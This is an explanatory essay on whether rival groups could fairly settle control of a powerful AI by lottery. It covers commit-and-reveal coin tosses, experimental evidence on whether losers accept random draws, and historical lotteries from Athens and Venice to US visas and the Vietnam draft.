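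Monitoring would be far harder across space. Tomasik imagines a congress for a cluster of galaxies where a message from the most distant ones takes 55 million years to reach the centre. Local rulers could destroy any inspectors who arrived. He suggests that every galaxy should contain a balanced mix of factions, which could keep each other in check. Alternatively, all parties could agree on one compromise before anyone leaves and spread it everywhere, so that nobody would gain by settling more than their share. Even so, he doubts that AI systems could preserve the same goals for billions of years.

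Forethought is "fairly unsure" whether rivals could enforce a deal with such high stakes, though more hopeful than not. It adds that leaders may find the most promising methods too strange or untested to rely on. An early deal would have to depend on these methods before anyone had much experience with them.

### Tossing a coin with someone you don't trust

Whether the loser will obey the result and whether the toss was fair are separate problems, and the second is much easier. Cryptographers have known since the early 1980s how two people who distrust each other can toss a coin from a distance. In a commit-and-reveal toss, both sides lock in a secret choice before either reveals it. The groups could do it as follows:

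1. They publish the rule. Each group will choose 0 or 1. If the numbers match, the ecologists win, and if they differ, the welfarists win.
2. Each group picks its number at random and writes it down with the group's name and a long string of random characters.
3. Each group runs this text through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any text into a short code. It then publishes the code.
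4. Once both codes are public, each group publishes its original text.
5. Anyone can run the two texts through the same function, check that they produce the published codes, and compare the numbers.

Nobody can feasibly work backwards from a code to the text, or find a second text that gives the same code, so neither group can change its number after seeing the other's. The random characters stop a group from running both possible texts through the function to see which one matches its rival's code. The name stops the ecologists from copying the welfarists' code, waiting for them to reveal their text, and then repeating it to produce a match. If either group picks its number at random and keeps it secret, the odds are even whatever the other does.

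For a 60–40 draw, each group can pick a number from 0 to 99. They add the two numbers and keep the last two digits, and the ecologists win if the result is below 60. If the groups pick 73 and 58, the sum is 131, so the result is 31 and the ecologists win.

The main weakness is that the last group to reveal its number learns the result first and can refuse to finish. With two groups, the rules can make a group that refuses lose the draw. With three or more, that is not enough, because a group that sees it has lost may withhold its number in the hope that the replacement procedure picks a winner it dislikes less.

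If the groups use a public randomness service, none of them makes the last move. These services publish a new random number at regular intervals, and the groups can agree in advance to use whichever number appears at noon on a certain day. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a service that publishes 512 random bits every minute. It signs and dates each record and links it to earlier ones, so anyone can check whether an old result has been altered.

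The operator of such a service might still know or choose a number in advance, and China would hardly let an American agency decide who controls a powerful AI. A service called drand reduces this risk by having several organisations produce each number together, so nobody can predict or control it unless enough of them collude. Two rivals could also add the service's number to their own secret numbers. A dishonest operator could then fix the result only by learning both secret numbers, though the rivals would again need a penalty for refusing to reveal them.

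A group with a better AI might break into its rival's computers and read the secret number before choosing its own. The groups could guard against this by rolling dice and keeping the numbers off any network until both codes were public.

A verifiable toss also helps a little with enforcement. A loser who revolts can't plausibly claim that the winner cheated, so allies and neutral countries know which side broke the agreement.

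### Testing whether a commitment would hold

*Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people honour a coin toss that nobody enforces. The experiment put 198 people into pairs, and partners competed with each other for a $1 prize in each of 30 rounds. A coin toss provisionally gave the prize to one partner. If either rejected the result, both could spend money on a contest, where each partner's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending. A loser who cared only about money should always have rejected the toss, because the contest was worth 25 cents on average and accepting was worth nothing.

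Losers accepted the result 58 per cent of the time when the toss was compulsory, 61 per cent when both partners had chosen it, and 78 per cent when each partner had to pay 5 cents for it. Kimbrough and colleagues think that paying signalled a willingness to cooperate. But both partners agreed to pay in only 26 per cent of rounds, so pairs avoided the contest in only 20 per cent of rounds, compared with 54 per cent when the toss was compulsory.

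The players also had a reason to be patient that rivals for permanent control would lack, since a player who lost one toss could expect to win about half of the later ones. Kimbrough and colleagues left the last round out of their analysis because behaviour changed near the end. A single draw for permanent control would also have no later rounds, and it would have no earlier ones either. A closer test would match strangers for one draw, offer a prize large enough to matter, and vary the loser's chance of winning a fight.

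For a jointly built AI, each side's experts could try to seize or corrupt a copy of the system before the draw, with a large reward for success. The groups could also hold trial draws for less powerful systems and see whether the losers handed them over. A handover is evidence of commitment only if the loser could have gained by refusing. If the welfarists gave up a system they had a 5 per cent chance of keeping, that would show only that they understood the odds. Giving up one they had a 40 per cent chance of keeping would mean more, but they might do it to win trust before a larger draw. Some trial draws would therefore need stakes high enough that the loser would gain more from keeping the system than from having a good reputation in the next draw.

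## Whether people accept the result of a lottery

Some of the losers who accepted the coin toss in Kimbrough and colleagues' experiment may have done so because they thought it was fair. If people also do this when the stakes are high, a draw for control of an AI would need less force to uphold it than if people cared only about their own gain.

People can call a lottery fair, choose it over another procedure, comply with it after losing, and still endorse it years later, but they may do some of these without the others. One welfarist might call a coin toss fair but refuse to let it decide the fate of wild animals. Another might agree to the toss and then fight the result, or obey it but always wish that her group had negotiated. Most experiments measure only one or two of these responses.

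### A bad result from a fair draw

Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, used two games to test whether people would accept a fair lottery in place of a fair share. The first was a version of the battle of the sexes, in which both players gain by agreeing but each prefers a different agreement. One player made a proposal, and the other accepted or rejected it. Adding an unbiased lottery to the possible proposals produced much the same pattern of acceptance and rejection as adding an equal allocation.

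In the second game, a random draw chose the offer. Players accepted an unequal offer more readily if the draw was unbiased than if it favoured one side. Existing economic models of fairness could not explain why reactions to the same offer depended on how the draw worked.

The first game tests whether people will agree to a lottery, and the second tests whether they comply after a bad draw. Both results support Broome's view that equal chances can partly replace equal shares. But in games of this kind, a player who rejects an offer usually gets nothing, so rejecting it is a protest that leaves the player worse off. A group that lost a draw for an AI might instead reject the result because it expected to gain from a fight.

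The second result is also a reason for caution about weighted draws. If one group has 80 per cent of the claims, an 80–20 draw may seem fair to that group and rigged to the other. Bolton and colleagues' results for unbiased draws do not show how losers react to unequal odds meant to reflect unequal claims.

### Giving a rival some of your chances

In a standard dictator game, one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. In *'Give me a chance!' An experiment in social decision under risk*, Krawczyk and Le Lec let the dictator share chances of winning a prize instead. In one condition, the players had independent draws, so both could win. In the other, only one could win, as in a draw for control. Each participant made decisions in both conditions and in a standard dictator game, and how much the dictator gave up by sharing varied.

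Many participants gave away some of their chances even when only one player could win. Someone who cared only about equal results would have no reason to do this, because one player would get the prize and the other nothing whatever the odds. But participants gave away less in this condition than in the others. People seem to care about the chances themselves as well as the results.

In *Social Preferences under Risk*, Gaudeul (2015) reports experiments in which people chose between a safe option and a gamble that affected someone else. They judged the gamble partly by whether its result would leave both players with equal payoffs. This fits Fleurbaey's distinction between a draw that one group must lose and a gamble that both groups win or lose together.

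These experiments measure what people choose when they hold all the power. The closest parallel is a country that is winning the race to build an AI and could offer its rival a chance of control. Freundt (2017) found that risk-averse dictators gave less when their own payoff became risky, so a cautious country in the lead might prefer to offer its rival a fixed share.

### Tossing a coin for a hospital bed

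Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, asked Dutch students about much graver but hypothetical decisions. In their main scenario, a car crash has critically injured a woman of 69 and a man of 32, and the hospital has only one intensive care unit free. The man caused the crash, but he has longer to live. Some participants judged which patient had the stronger case. Others chose between saving the woman, saving the man and tossing a coin.

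In the first experiment, most of the 119 students judged the two cases equally strong, but few would toss the coin. Keren and Teigen then tried a scenario about two patients who need the same kidney, and two scenarios about less serious matters.

| Decision | Judged the arguments equally strong | Would toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Which crash victim to save | 59% | 17% |
| Who gets the kidney | 53% | 26% |
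| Whose name goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or concert | 42% | 52% |

The gap between judging and choosing was large only when lives were at stake. In later repeats of the crash scenario, support for the coin was between 23 and 31 per cent, so the result does not depend on one unusual group of students.

Participants didn't always call the coin toss fair, although Keren and Teigen describe it as "inappropriate but fair". When 45 students had to pick the fairest way to choose between the crash victims, only 36 per cent picked the coin. In another experiment, participants who had not yet seen another version of the story rated the coin's fairness at about 3 out of 10 on average. The coin did well only against other random methods, such as having a nurse draw a name blindly.

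The wording also made a large difference. In one experiment, 30 per cent would toss a coin to choose the patient, 67 per cent would "use a random device", and 78 per cent would give both patients "an equal chance". A survey that asked whether rival groups should have an equal chance of controlling an AI might therefore find a large majority in favour, even if most of those people would object to the actual draw.

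Improving the loser's prospects did not make people more willing to toss a coin. Keren and Teigen told some participants that the hospital had a second, older unit, so the losing patient would have a 40 per cent chance of survival and the winner 80 per cent. In this group 29 per cent chose the coin, compared with 31 per cent when the loser would certainly die. Each group had only 45 people, and a 40 per cent chance of survival is still grim. But guarantees for the losing side may do less to make a lottery acceptable than their effect on expected payoffs suggests.

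Two other changes made the coin more acceptable. When the story stressed that both doctors were very stubborn, support for the coin rose from 23 to 48 per cent. In the kidney scenario, making one patient a distant relative of the doctor raised the coin's average rating from 3.7 to 5.5 out of 10. Both conditions could apply in a dispute over a powerful AI, since the rivals may be deadlocked and the developer who would otherwise decide may favour one of them.

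All these participants were deciding for other people, so the result didn't affect them. The experiments measured whether people called a coin toss fair or chose it, not whether they would comply with the result. They also left out compromise, because two patients can't share one bed. Only a minority accepted a coin toss even when no compromise was possible, and probably fewer would accept one if there were a compromise both sides could tolerate.

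### Preferring a contest to a draw

Bouacida and Foucart (2025), in *Rituals of Reason*, asked people to choose between procedures that would decide their own payoffs. In their second experiment, 577 US residents chose how to allocate a $2 reward that half of them would receive. One option was always a lottery, and for about half of the participants the other was rock-paper-scissors, which was just as unpredictable and gave the same overall chance of winning.

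Of those offered rock-paper-scissors, 78 per cent chose it over the lottery. The remaining participants were offered an alternative called Time instead, and 56 per cent chose it over the lottery. Only 18 of the 577 participants said they would switch to the other procedure without being paid. Those who chose rock-paper-scissors wanted an average of $1.41 to switch, more than the $1 that either procedure was worth on average. This figure is hard to take literally, but it suggests that their preference was more than a whim.

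Overconfidence explains part of the result. Although only half could win, 73 per cent expected to win at rock-paper-scissors, compared with 56 per cent for the lottery. But Bouacida and Foucart found that 63 per cent of people who expected to win only the lottery still chose rock-paper-scissors. They conclude that people dislike lotteries, particularly when the alternative looks like a contest of merit, and like to feel in control.

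Keren and Teigen recall that a coin toss sent Italy to the final of the 1968 European Championship after a drawn semi-final against the Soviet Union. People disliked this so much that penalty kicks replaced the coin toss.

Rivals for control of an AI might likewise prefer a race to a lottery with the same odds, because each could tell itself that it would win on merit. This preference is harmless in rock-paper-scissors, but a race to build an AI could start a war or lead both sides to neglect safety.

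Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024) argue that people are happy to let chance decide the fate of others but are much less willing to be the subject of a lottery themselves. Users may therefore not agree to a lottery among their values, even if the developer finds it natural. Keren and Teigen's results suggest that people are also less willing to draw lots for others when lives are at stake.

### Which random procedures seem fair

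Rivals who agree to a lottery still have to choose its form. In *On the Fairness of Random Procedures*, Eliaz and Rubinstein asked 677 people from 58 countries, all current or former students of game theory, to compare pairs of procedures that should give everyone the same chances.

One pair consisted of two versions of random dictatorship for choosing between two exam dates for a class. In one, the organisers pick a student at random and ask that student to choose. In the other, every student hands in a note with a name and a choice, and the organisers draw one note. Only 5 per cent thought it fairer to pick a student first, while 52 per cent thought it fairer to collect notes from everyone and 43 per cent saw no difference. Eliaz and Rubinstein suggest that people value taking an active part. If so, this is a reason to collect every principal's ballot before the draw.

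Two of the other comparisons also bear on how to run a draw for an AI.

| Decision | Procedure more people thought fairer | Other procedure | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which worker who failed an exam to fire | Mark all the exams, then draw a name from those who failed (40%) | Mark the exams in random order and fire the first worker to fail (6%) | 54% |
| Which twin gets their mother's kidney | A doctor tosses the coin (31%) | The mother tosses the coin (10%) | 58% |

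The first result supports keeping everyone on an equal footing for as long as possible, which is another reason to build the AI jointly and draw lots only when it is ready. The second suggests that an outsider should run the draw. But the mother's case is special, because people may only have wanted to spare her the guilt.

About 31 per cent of participants saw no difference between the procedures in at least three of the four comparisons that Eliaz and Rubinstein used to classify them. Another 30 per cent almost always favoured the procedure that seemed intuitively fairer. People who have studied game theory are probably more likely to notice that two procedures give the same odds, so the form of a draw may matter more to the general public. The study measured only which procedures people called fairer, and someone who prefers notes to a randomly chosen student may still prefer a vote to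 both.

### Lotteries compared with negotiation

Switzerland's search for nuclear waste sites provides a more direct comparison. *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions* (Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey, 1997) studied how acceptable people find different ways of choosing a site. According to Keren and Teigen's account, only 26 per cent of a large representative sample found a lottery acceptable. Larger shares accepted negotiation, a decision by foreign experts, and the existing procedure, which required approval by parliament.

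Hosting a waste site is somewhat like losing a lottery for control of an AI, because the host community bears a lasting burden that most others escape. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues conclude that lotteries are acceptable only for choosing among options that are already efficient. Principals who followed this advice would first rule out any arrangement that could be improved for everyone, then draw lots among the rest.

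The survey measured whether people called a procedure acceptable. It did not follow communities that had lost a lottery or a negotiation, so it can't show which group would have resisted more. People who prefer negotiation may also still dislike some negotiated results. Krütli, Stauffacher and colleagues asked people to rank descriptions of how Switzerland might choose a waste site. In all three of their studies, people ranked descriptions with a fair process highest and those with a bad outcome lowest. The distribution of burdens had little effect on the rankings.

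Talking before a decision can make people more satisfied with it. In an experiment in Kenya, Grillos (2019, *Deliberation improves collective decisions*) found that deliberation was associated with greater agreement with the outcome and a stronger sense that it was fair. The evidence that it changed people's behaviour was weaker. Supporters of compromise and supporters of lotteries therefore can't assume that people will abide by a result just because they praise it or call it fair.

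### What people do after losing

*Decision-Making Procedures*, by Aldashev, Kirchsteiger and Sebald, reports a field experiment in which some people typed in data and others checked the typists' work for higher pay. The typists put in more effort when they had got the worse job by a random draw than when somebody had assigned it to them directly.

This evidence comes from how people behaved in real, paid work, and it suggests that a fair draw can reduce resentment. But the typists still earned a wage and could protest only by working less. The losers of a draw for control of an AI might get nothing and have much stronger ways to resist.

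Losers can also become destructive when the odds are unequal. In an experiment by Sugden and Wang (2020), two players drew cards and the higher card won, but one player could replace cards more often than the other. The winner received nine tickets in a prize draw and the loser three. The loser could then take three of the winner's tickets, but two of them would be destroyed, leaving the winner with six and the loser with four. The winner could then strike back. About two-thirds of the losers started a feud. Sugden and Wang reported anger and resentment after a game with unequal rules.

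Chlaß (2026), in *Purely Procedural Preferences in Auctions*, argues that design errors undermine this conclusion. Extra replacement cards improve a player's odds, so players may have resented their worse odds rather than the unequal rules. The feud also gave losers more options than winners, which could itself have caused resentment. The first objection matters little for a weighted draw, because its losers would have had worse odds too. The second matters more, because the feud may have produced some of the hostility it was supposed to measure.

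In a separate game, Chlaß gave one player far more power over the result than the other. The stronger players tended to compensate the weaker ones, who would cut everyone's payoff to zero if they didn't get enough. A group with better odds in a draw for control of an AI might therefore reduce the risk of revolt by offering its rival something before the draw.

### From small prizes to permanent control

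These results are a poor guide to how people would behave after losing a lottery for permanent control of an AI. The stakes in the experiments were small or imaginary, and Keren and Teigen found that support for a coin toss fell as the stakes rose. They also suggest that people especially object to randomness when a decision involves values they think nobody should trade away. Losing $2 to a stranger doesn't involve such values, but a decision about who controls an AI would for many ecologists and welfarists.

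None of the studies measured whether losers still endorsed the procedure long afterwards. This is a serious gap, because a draw for permanent control would have to remain acceptable to the losers long after they had seen what the winner did with the AI.

A better experiment would recruit people who already hold opposing values. Groups of five committed ecologists could each face a group of five committed animal welfarists, with an AI agent ready to spend $10,000 on projects over the following year. The organisers would assign each pair of groups at random to one of four arrangements:

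- A fair draw gives one group full control of the budget.
- An official chooses the winner without giving a reason.
- The groups divide the budget equally.
- The groups negotiate, with a fair draw if they fail to agree.

All participants would rate the fairness of each arrangement and choose the one they wanted before learning which they would use. One choice would resemble one in *Sharing or gambling on risk attitudes in social contexts*, where an executive can either split funding with another manager or argue for backing only one project and risk losing out.

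Once the groups knew the result, either could secretly challenge it, with a 40 per cent chance of taking the whole budget. A challenge would cost each side $1,000. It would be worth $3,000 on average to a group that had lost everything, but would make no financial sense for a group that already controlled half. If losers often challenged the official's decision but rarely challenged the draw, the fairness of the draw would be the likely reason. If they rarely challenged either, they might just dislike conflict.

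The organisers should count every pair assigned to negotiation, including those that fail to agree. If they counted only successful deals, they would be comparing the most cooperative pairs with everyone else.

A year later, after the groups had seen how the money was spent, the organisers could offer a second budget and ask which arrangement they wanted this time. People who had lost the first draw but chose another lottery would show that they still endorsed the method when real money was at stake. The second budget would have to be a surprise, because groups that expected one might accept the first result to protect their reputations.

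The experiment would need about 150 pairs per arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two arrangements if, say, 60 per cent of pairs left the result unchallenged under one and 75 per cent under the other. That means 1,500 people and $1.5 million for each arrangement. A smaller number of pairs could repeat the experiment with budgets of $1,000 and $100,000. If losers challenged the draw more often as the budget grew, it would be unwise to rely on their sense of fairness in a draw for permanent control. If they didn't, that would be encouraging, but it would be limited evidence about permanent control, because a group that gives up $100,000 can still hope to win the next argument.

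## Where societies have used lotteries

Governments have used lotteries to fill public offices, share out scarce goods and choose soldiers. These lotteries have made people live with the results for decades, which no experiment can do.

### Public office in Athens

Athenians of the fourth century BC filled most public posts by lot. The historian Mogens Herman Hansen counts about 1,100 officials chosen by lot each year and about 100 elected. The largest group was the council of 500, which prepared business for the citizens' assembly. Each of the ten tribes supplied 50 members, chosen from male citizens aged 30 or over. They served for a year, and nobody could serve more than twice, so the council's 15,000 places over 30 years went to at least 7,500 men. A man who lost the draw kept his vote in the assembly and could try again the next year. Women, slaves and resident foreigners could never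 enter the draw.

Athenians chose jurors with an allotment machine called a kleroterion, a stone slab with rows of slots. Volunteers handed in tickets with their names on, and an official put these in the slots, five to a row. He then poured black and white balls into a tube on the side and released one for each row. If the ball was white, all five men in the row served that day, and if it was black, they went home. If 250 men volunteered for 100 places, the official used 20 white balls and 30 black ones, so each man had a 40 per cent chance of serving. The draw took place on the morning of the trial, which left little time to bribe anyone.

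Choosing officials by lot also made it harder for rich families to monopolise office. Aristotle reports that the city of Heraea switched from elections to lots because the men who canvassed hardest kept winning.

Athenians vetted the men they chose by lot. Before taking office, each man went through a public scrutiny of his citizenship, his treatment of his parents and his military service. Any citizen could object, and a man whom the council rejected could appeal to a court. Auditors checked officials' accounts at the end of the year. But the scrutiny did not test competence, and Socrates' accusers complained that he mocked the lot by pointing out that nobody would choose a ship's pilot that way. The Athenians shared this concern when it came to military commanders, so they elected ten generals a year and could re-elect them without limit, as they did Pericles for about 15 years running.

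### Lots against factions in Venice and Florence

From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, the nobles of Venice combined lots with votes to choose their head of state, the doge. They first drew 30 members of the Great Council, the assembly of nobles, and then drew nine of those 30. The nine chose 40 others, a lot reduced the 40 to 12, and further rounds of voting and drawing lots followed.

| Round | Men left after the lot | Men they then chose | Votes each choice needed |
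|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 40 | 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 45 | 7 |
| 4 | 11 | 41 | 9 |

The last 41 men elected the doge, who needed at least 25 votes.

The lots made it hard for a faction to know whom to bribe, and the high voting thresholds made it hard to exploit a lucky draw. A faction that included 60 per cent of the nobles would have had only about a 23 per cent chance of getting the seven of nine seats it needed to choose the 40 by itself. In *Electing the Doge of Venice* (2007), the computer scientists Miranda Mowbray and Dieter Gollmann conclude that the procedure gave minorities some opportunities while still favouring popular candidates.

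The doge served for life, but he had to swear an oath that limited his powers, and he could do little without his councillors. After his death, officials examined his conduct and could make his heirs pay for abuses. Families whose candidate lost kept their seats in the Great Council and could compete for other offices.

In Florence, the names of men who had passed a secret vote were put in bags, and every two months officials drew the nine members of the city's government. They set aside the name of anyone who owed taxes or whose relatives had served too recently. When the Medici family came to power in 1434, it kept the draws but had trusted officials decide which names went into the bags. The Medici could then accept almost any result. A random draw offers little protection if one side controls the list of candidates.

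### Health insurance and medical school

In 2008, Oregon had room for about 10,000 more poor adults in a public health insurance programme. About 90,000 people signed up, and the state drew roughly 35,000 of them by lottery over several months. Those drawn could then apply, and the state checked most of the conditions at that stage. Only about 30 per cent of those drawn enrolled, because many did not return the forms in time and others earned too much. People the state turned down could ask for a hearing.

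People who lost could still go to emergency rooms and charity clinics, and many became eligible when Oregon expanded public insurance in 2014. But when the economist Amy Finkelstein and colleagues compared winners with losers in *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (2012), they found that after about a year the winners had used more health care, had fewer medical debts and reported better health.

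The Netherlands used lotteries for places at medical school for decades, with better odds for applicants with higher school grades. In the 1990s Meike Vernooy, whose average was 9.6 out of 10, lost the draw three times, which caused an outcry. Parliament then guaranteed places to applicants with an average of at least 8. In 2017 it abolished the lottery, and universities had to rank applicants by tests, grades or interviews. Critics objected that this favoured families who could pay for coaching, and that small differences in scores were poor predictors of who would make a good doctor. Since the 2024 intake, universities have been free to use lotteries again.

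The Dutch case shows that people may reject a lottery when one candidate clearly has a much stronger claim, and may come to doubt a ranking that depends on differences too small to mean much.

### Weighted odds for US work visas

American employers use the H-1B visa to hire foreign graduates for skilled jobs. The government limits new visas for most private employers to a total of 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees. When demand exceeded supply, it used to hold a lottery in which, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, everyone had an equal chance whatever their wage or job.

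Some people improved those odds by getting several employers to register them, because each registration was a separate entry. In the 2023 draw, more than half of the about 780,000 registrations were for people who had more than one. Since 2024, the draw has selected people instead of registrations, which removes the advantage.

A rule in force since 27 February 2026 replaced equal odds in the US lottery for H-1B work visas with odds weighted by wage level. The government sorts jobs into four levels by comparing the offered salary with local pay for similar work. The lowest level gets one entry in the draw and the highest gets four, but a computer still chooses the winners at random, according to National Law Review's *Weighted Odds* (2026). Mondaq's *2026 H-1B Cap Lottery Registration And Key Changes To Selection Process* reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) estimated the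 chances at about 15, 31, 46 and 61 per cent, from the lowest level to the highest.

These estimates are exact multiples of the first. This overstates the advantage of extra entries in a draw with many winners, because nobody can win twice. If one entry had a 20 per cent chance, four would have about a 59 per cent chance, not 80. In a draw with only one winner, such as a draw for control of an AI, four entries would give exactly four times the chance of one.

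The weights also create new reasons to cheat, so the rule uses the lowest wage level that applies. Mondaq's *USCIS Unveils Weighted H-1B Lottery Selection System* describes a software engineer with a salary of $130,000. She gets four entries if she works only in Montgomery, Alabama, but only one if she also works in Boston, where pay is higher. The lowest wage level also counts when several employers register the same person.

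*美国H-1B新政* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that registrations for the first weighted H-1B draw fell from 344,000 to 212,000 and that nearly 40 per cent succeeded. Only 17.7 per cent of the winners were at the lowest wage level. The fall in registrations helps explain why overall odds were better than DHS had predicted. *H-1B FY2027* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that all 85,000 places are full and that there will be no second draw this year.

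Applicants who lose can enter again the next year if an employer still wants them, though some have to leave the United States. Foreign students who graduate there can usually work in the country for one year, or up to three in science and technology, so some get several attempts.

Employers and workers who object to the visa rules can go to court. On 30 September 2026, a federal court in California blocked a separate $100,000 payment for some H-1B workers, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*. That ruling does not change the weighted draw. In August, DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition under the cap. The department presents this fee as a way to recover costs, but price would also take over much of the lottery's role in deciding who gets a visa.

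DHS had to decide what made one claim stronger than another, and it chose salary. A hospital might have preferred to weight claims by the shortage of nurses, and a university might have preferred the value of research. Principals competing for control of an AI would have no equivalent authority to set the odds of their lottery.

### The draft lottery of 1969

On 1 December 1969, US officials put 366 capsules in a glass container, one for each possible birthday, and drew them by hand. The first capsule drawn held the date 14 September, so men born on that date got number 1. The draw covered men born between 1944 and 1950, and in 1970 the army called them up in order as far as number 195.

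Local draft boards had previously called older men first, which left many waiting years to learn whether they would go to Vietnam. The lottery limited the main period of risk to one year. Men still faced unequal risk, because boards could excuse students, men with dependants and men who failed the medical. A man with a low number could appeal his board's decision or apply to be a conscientious objector, but he risked prison if he simply refused to serve.

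The draw was badly flawed because officials had loaded the capsules month by month, starting with January, and had not mixed them enough. A fair draw would give each month an average number close to 183.5, but January's average was 201 and December's was 122. Of the 31 birthdays in December, 26 fell within the first 195 numbers, compared with 14 of the 31 in January.

The statistician Stephen Fienberg (1971) examined the problem in *Randomization and Social Affairs*. The correlation between the day of the year and the draft number was about −0.23, where 0 would mean no linear relationship. Fewer than one in 50,000 fair draws would produce a correlation that strong in either direction. The government let the results stand, but for the next lottery it used two drums, one for birthdays and one for numbers, and prepared both with tables of random numbers.

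Nobody seems to have planned the bias or known about it before the draw, so men born in December appeared to have the same chance as everyone else. If fairness depends on objective chances, as Otsuka suggests, the draw was still unfair to them. A commit-and-reveal toss would avoid badly mixed capsules, though it would need its own checks.

### How draft numbers changed men's politics

Because the numbers were close to random, researchers could use them to study the effects of losing. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker's *Caught in the Draft* (2011) used interviews with men who had been high school seniors in 1965. It focused on those who had been preparing for college, since student deferments had kept most of them out of the army until the lottery.

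By 1973, men with low numbers were more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote for Democrats than men with high numbers. They were also more likely to have left the party they had supported as teenagers. Some of these differences lasted into the 1990s. Many men with low numbers never served, so the threat of being called up seems to have been enough to change their views.

The study included only a few hundred men, and later work casts doubt on how long the effect lasted. In *Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes or Behavior?* (2019), Donald Green, Tiffany Davenport and Kolby Hanson found no convincing sign of lasting differences.

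Neither study shows whether men with low numbers thought the lottery was unfair. They may have blamed the war and the politicians who ran it. But losing a draw can turn people against the policy it serves, even if they accept the draw. A group that lost a draw for control of an AI might obey the result but become more hostile to everything the winner did.

### Conscription in Denmark and Germany today

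Denmark still has a conscription lottery but hardly needs it. All healthy young adults enter the system at 18, and women have entered on the same terms as men since July 2025. According to Reuters' *Denmark begins extended military conscription in response to Russia, Trump* (2026), the army takes volunteers first and uses the lottery only to fill the remaining places. Главком's *Обов'язковий призов для жінок. У Данії набули чинності нові правила*, a Ukrainian news report citing the Danish armed forces, puts the share of volunteers in recent years at over 99 per cent.

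That may change, because standard service rose from four months to 11 in August 2026 and Denmark wants 7,500 conscripts a year by 2033, up from 5,000. If fewer people volunteer for the longer service, more will have to be chosen by lot. The Danish system resembles bargaining with a lottery as the fallback, since the draw decides who serves only when there are too few volunteers.

In 2025, Germany debated a conscription lottery but did not introduce one. *Losverfahren und Wehrgerechtigkeit* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025), a paper from the German parliament's research service, traces the idea's history. Laws of 1874 and 1960 both put conscripts in order by lot. In the 2025 debate, the conservative parties in government proposed drawing lots for medical examinations and call-up if too few people volunteered. Newspapers mocked the plan as a "lottery army", a survey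 found broad opposition, and the head of the armed forces said he would rather examine everyone of the relevant age.

The research service also explains why German law treats some lotteries as easier to justify than others. Lots decide tied constituency elections and some university places. A conscription lottery is harder to justify because conscription restricts a person's freedom, whereas a university place is a benefit. A legal scholar it cites thinks officials should turn to chance only when relevant criteria fail to settle the matter. This is close to Broome's view that a lottery is a substitute for satisfying equal claims directly.

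The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Wehrdienstes* (2025), the law that came out of the dispute, makes random selection a last resort. Parliament would first have to pass another law to bring back conscription. A draw could then be held only if there were more suitable men than the armed forces needed and every other measure had failed to resolve this. A further provision would have to set out how the draw worked.

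For now, Germany relies on volunteers. Men must answer a questionnaire when they turn 18. ntv's *Bundeswehr beginnt mit Pflicht-Musterungen* (2026) reports that compulsory medical examinations will begin nationwide in July 2027. On 8 November 2026, Deutschlandfunk's *Söder* (2026) reported that the Bavarian leader Markus Söder wanted a return to real conscription, while the defence minister thought volunteers would probably be enough. Five days later, Reuters' *SPD-Fraktionsvize Möller hält Wehrpflicht-Debatte vorerst für beendet* (2026) reported that recruitment was just above the range required by law and that a senior Social Democrat considered the debate over for the time being.

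Resistance to military service has grown in Germany even without a draw. Germans filed 16,869 applications for conscientious objector status in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 3,879 in the same period of 2025. The rules for volunteers and reservists were changing at the same time, so these figures are weak evidence of how people would react to a lottery.

### What most of these lotteries had in common

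Most of these draws allotted something limited, such as a year in office, a visa or a period of military service. Losers kept their other rights, and many could enter again. The organisers usually decided before the draw who was eligible, and a government stronger than any participant enforced the result. The things at stake were also hard to divide, since half a council seat or half a place at medical school is of little use.

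The exceptions show which of these conditions a society can relax. Oregon checked eligibility after its draw, which caused delays and left places empty, but the lottery remained workable. Conscription was formally temporary, but the loss was permanent for men who died in Vietnam. The state could impose a draw with such high stakes because it could imprison those who refused to go.

Some lotteries have decided who holds office for life. In 2012, a blindfolded boy drew the name of the next Coptic Orthodox pope, Tawadros II, from a bowl containing three names. Electors had already chosen the three candidates, who all belonged to the same church and accepted its doctrines. Venice made similar preparations when it chose a doge for life. Neither case resembles a draw between groups that each consider the other's aims disastrous.

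The most troubling exception is the US state of Georgia, which gave away land by lottery between 1805 and 1833. The winners, most of them white men, could keep it permanently. In 1832, the state drew lots for land that belonged to the Cherokee. The Cherokee were excluded from the draw, and US troops drove them out six years later. The odds may have been fair among the people who entered, but the lottery helped them take what belonged to others. Two groups that drew lots for control of an AI could likewise take what belongs to people outside the draw.

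A single draw for lasting control of an AI would meet few of the usual conditions for a lottery. Control might be indivisible, but it would not be limited or temporary, and the losers might have no later draw to enter. The rivals would have to agree on who was eligible without an accepted authority to decide. An outside body might enforce the result at first, but the winner could soon become too strong for that body to restrain. Athens filled most government posts by lot but did not choose its generals that way.

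Few societies have faced a comparable choice, and people who already held power had an obvious reason not to risk it in a lottery, however fair. So this history doesn't show that a lottery for permanent control would be unfair or would fail. The long use of lotteries for juries and visas also doesn't show that losers would accept this one, because most people who lost those lotteries gave up far less.

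There is better precedent for using lotteries in smaller decisions about a shared AI. The principals could check candidates for conflicts of interest, then draw lots for short terms on a board that audits the AI. They could also follow Venice and choose by lot who negotiates a compromise, so that nobody knows in advance whom to bribe or threaten.
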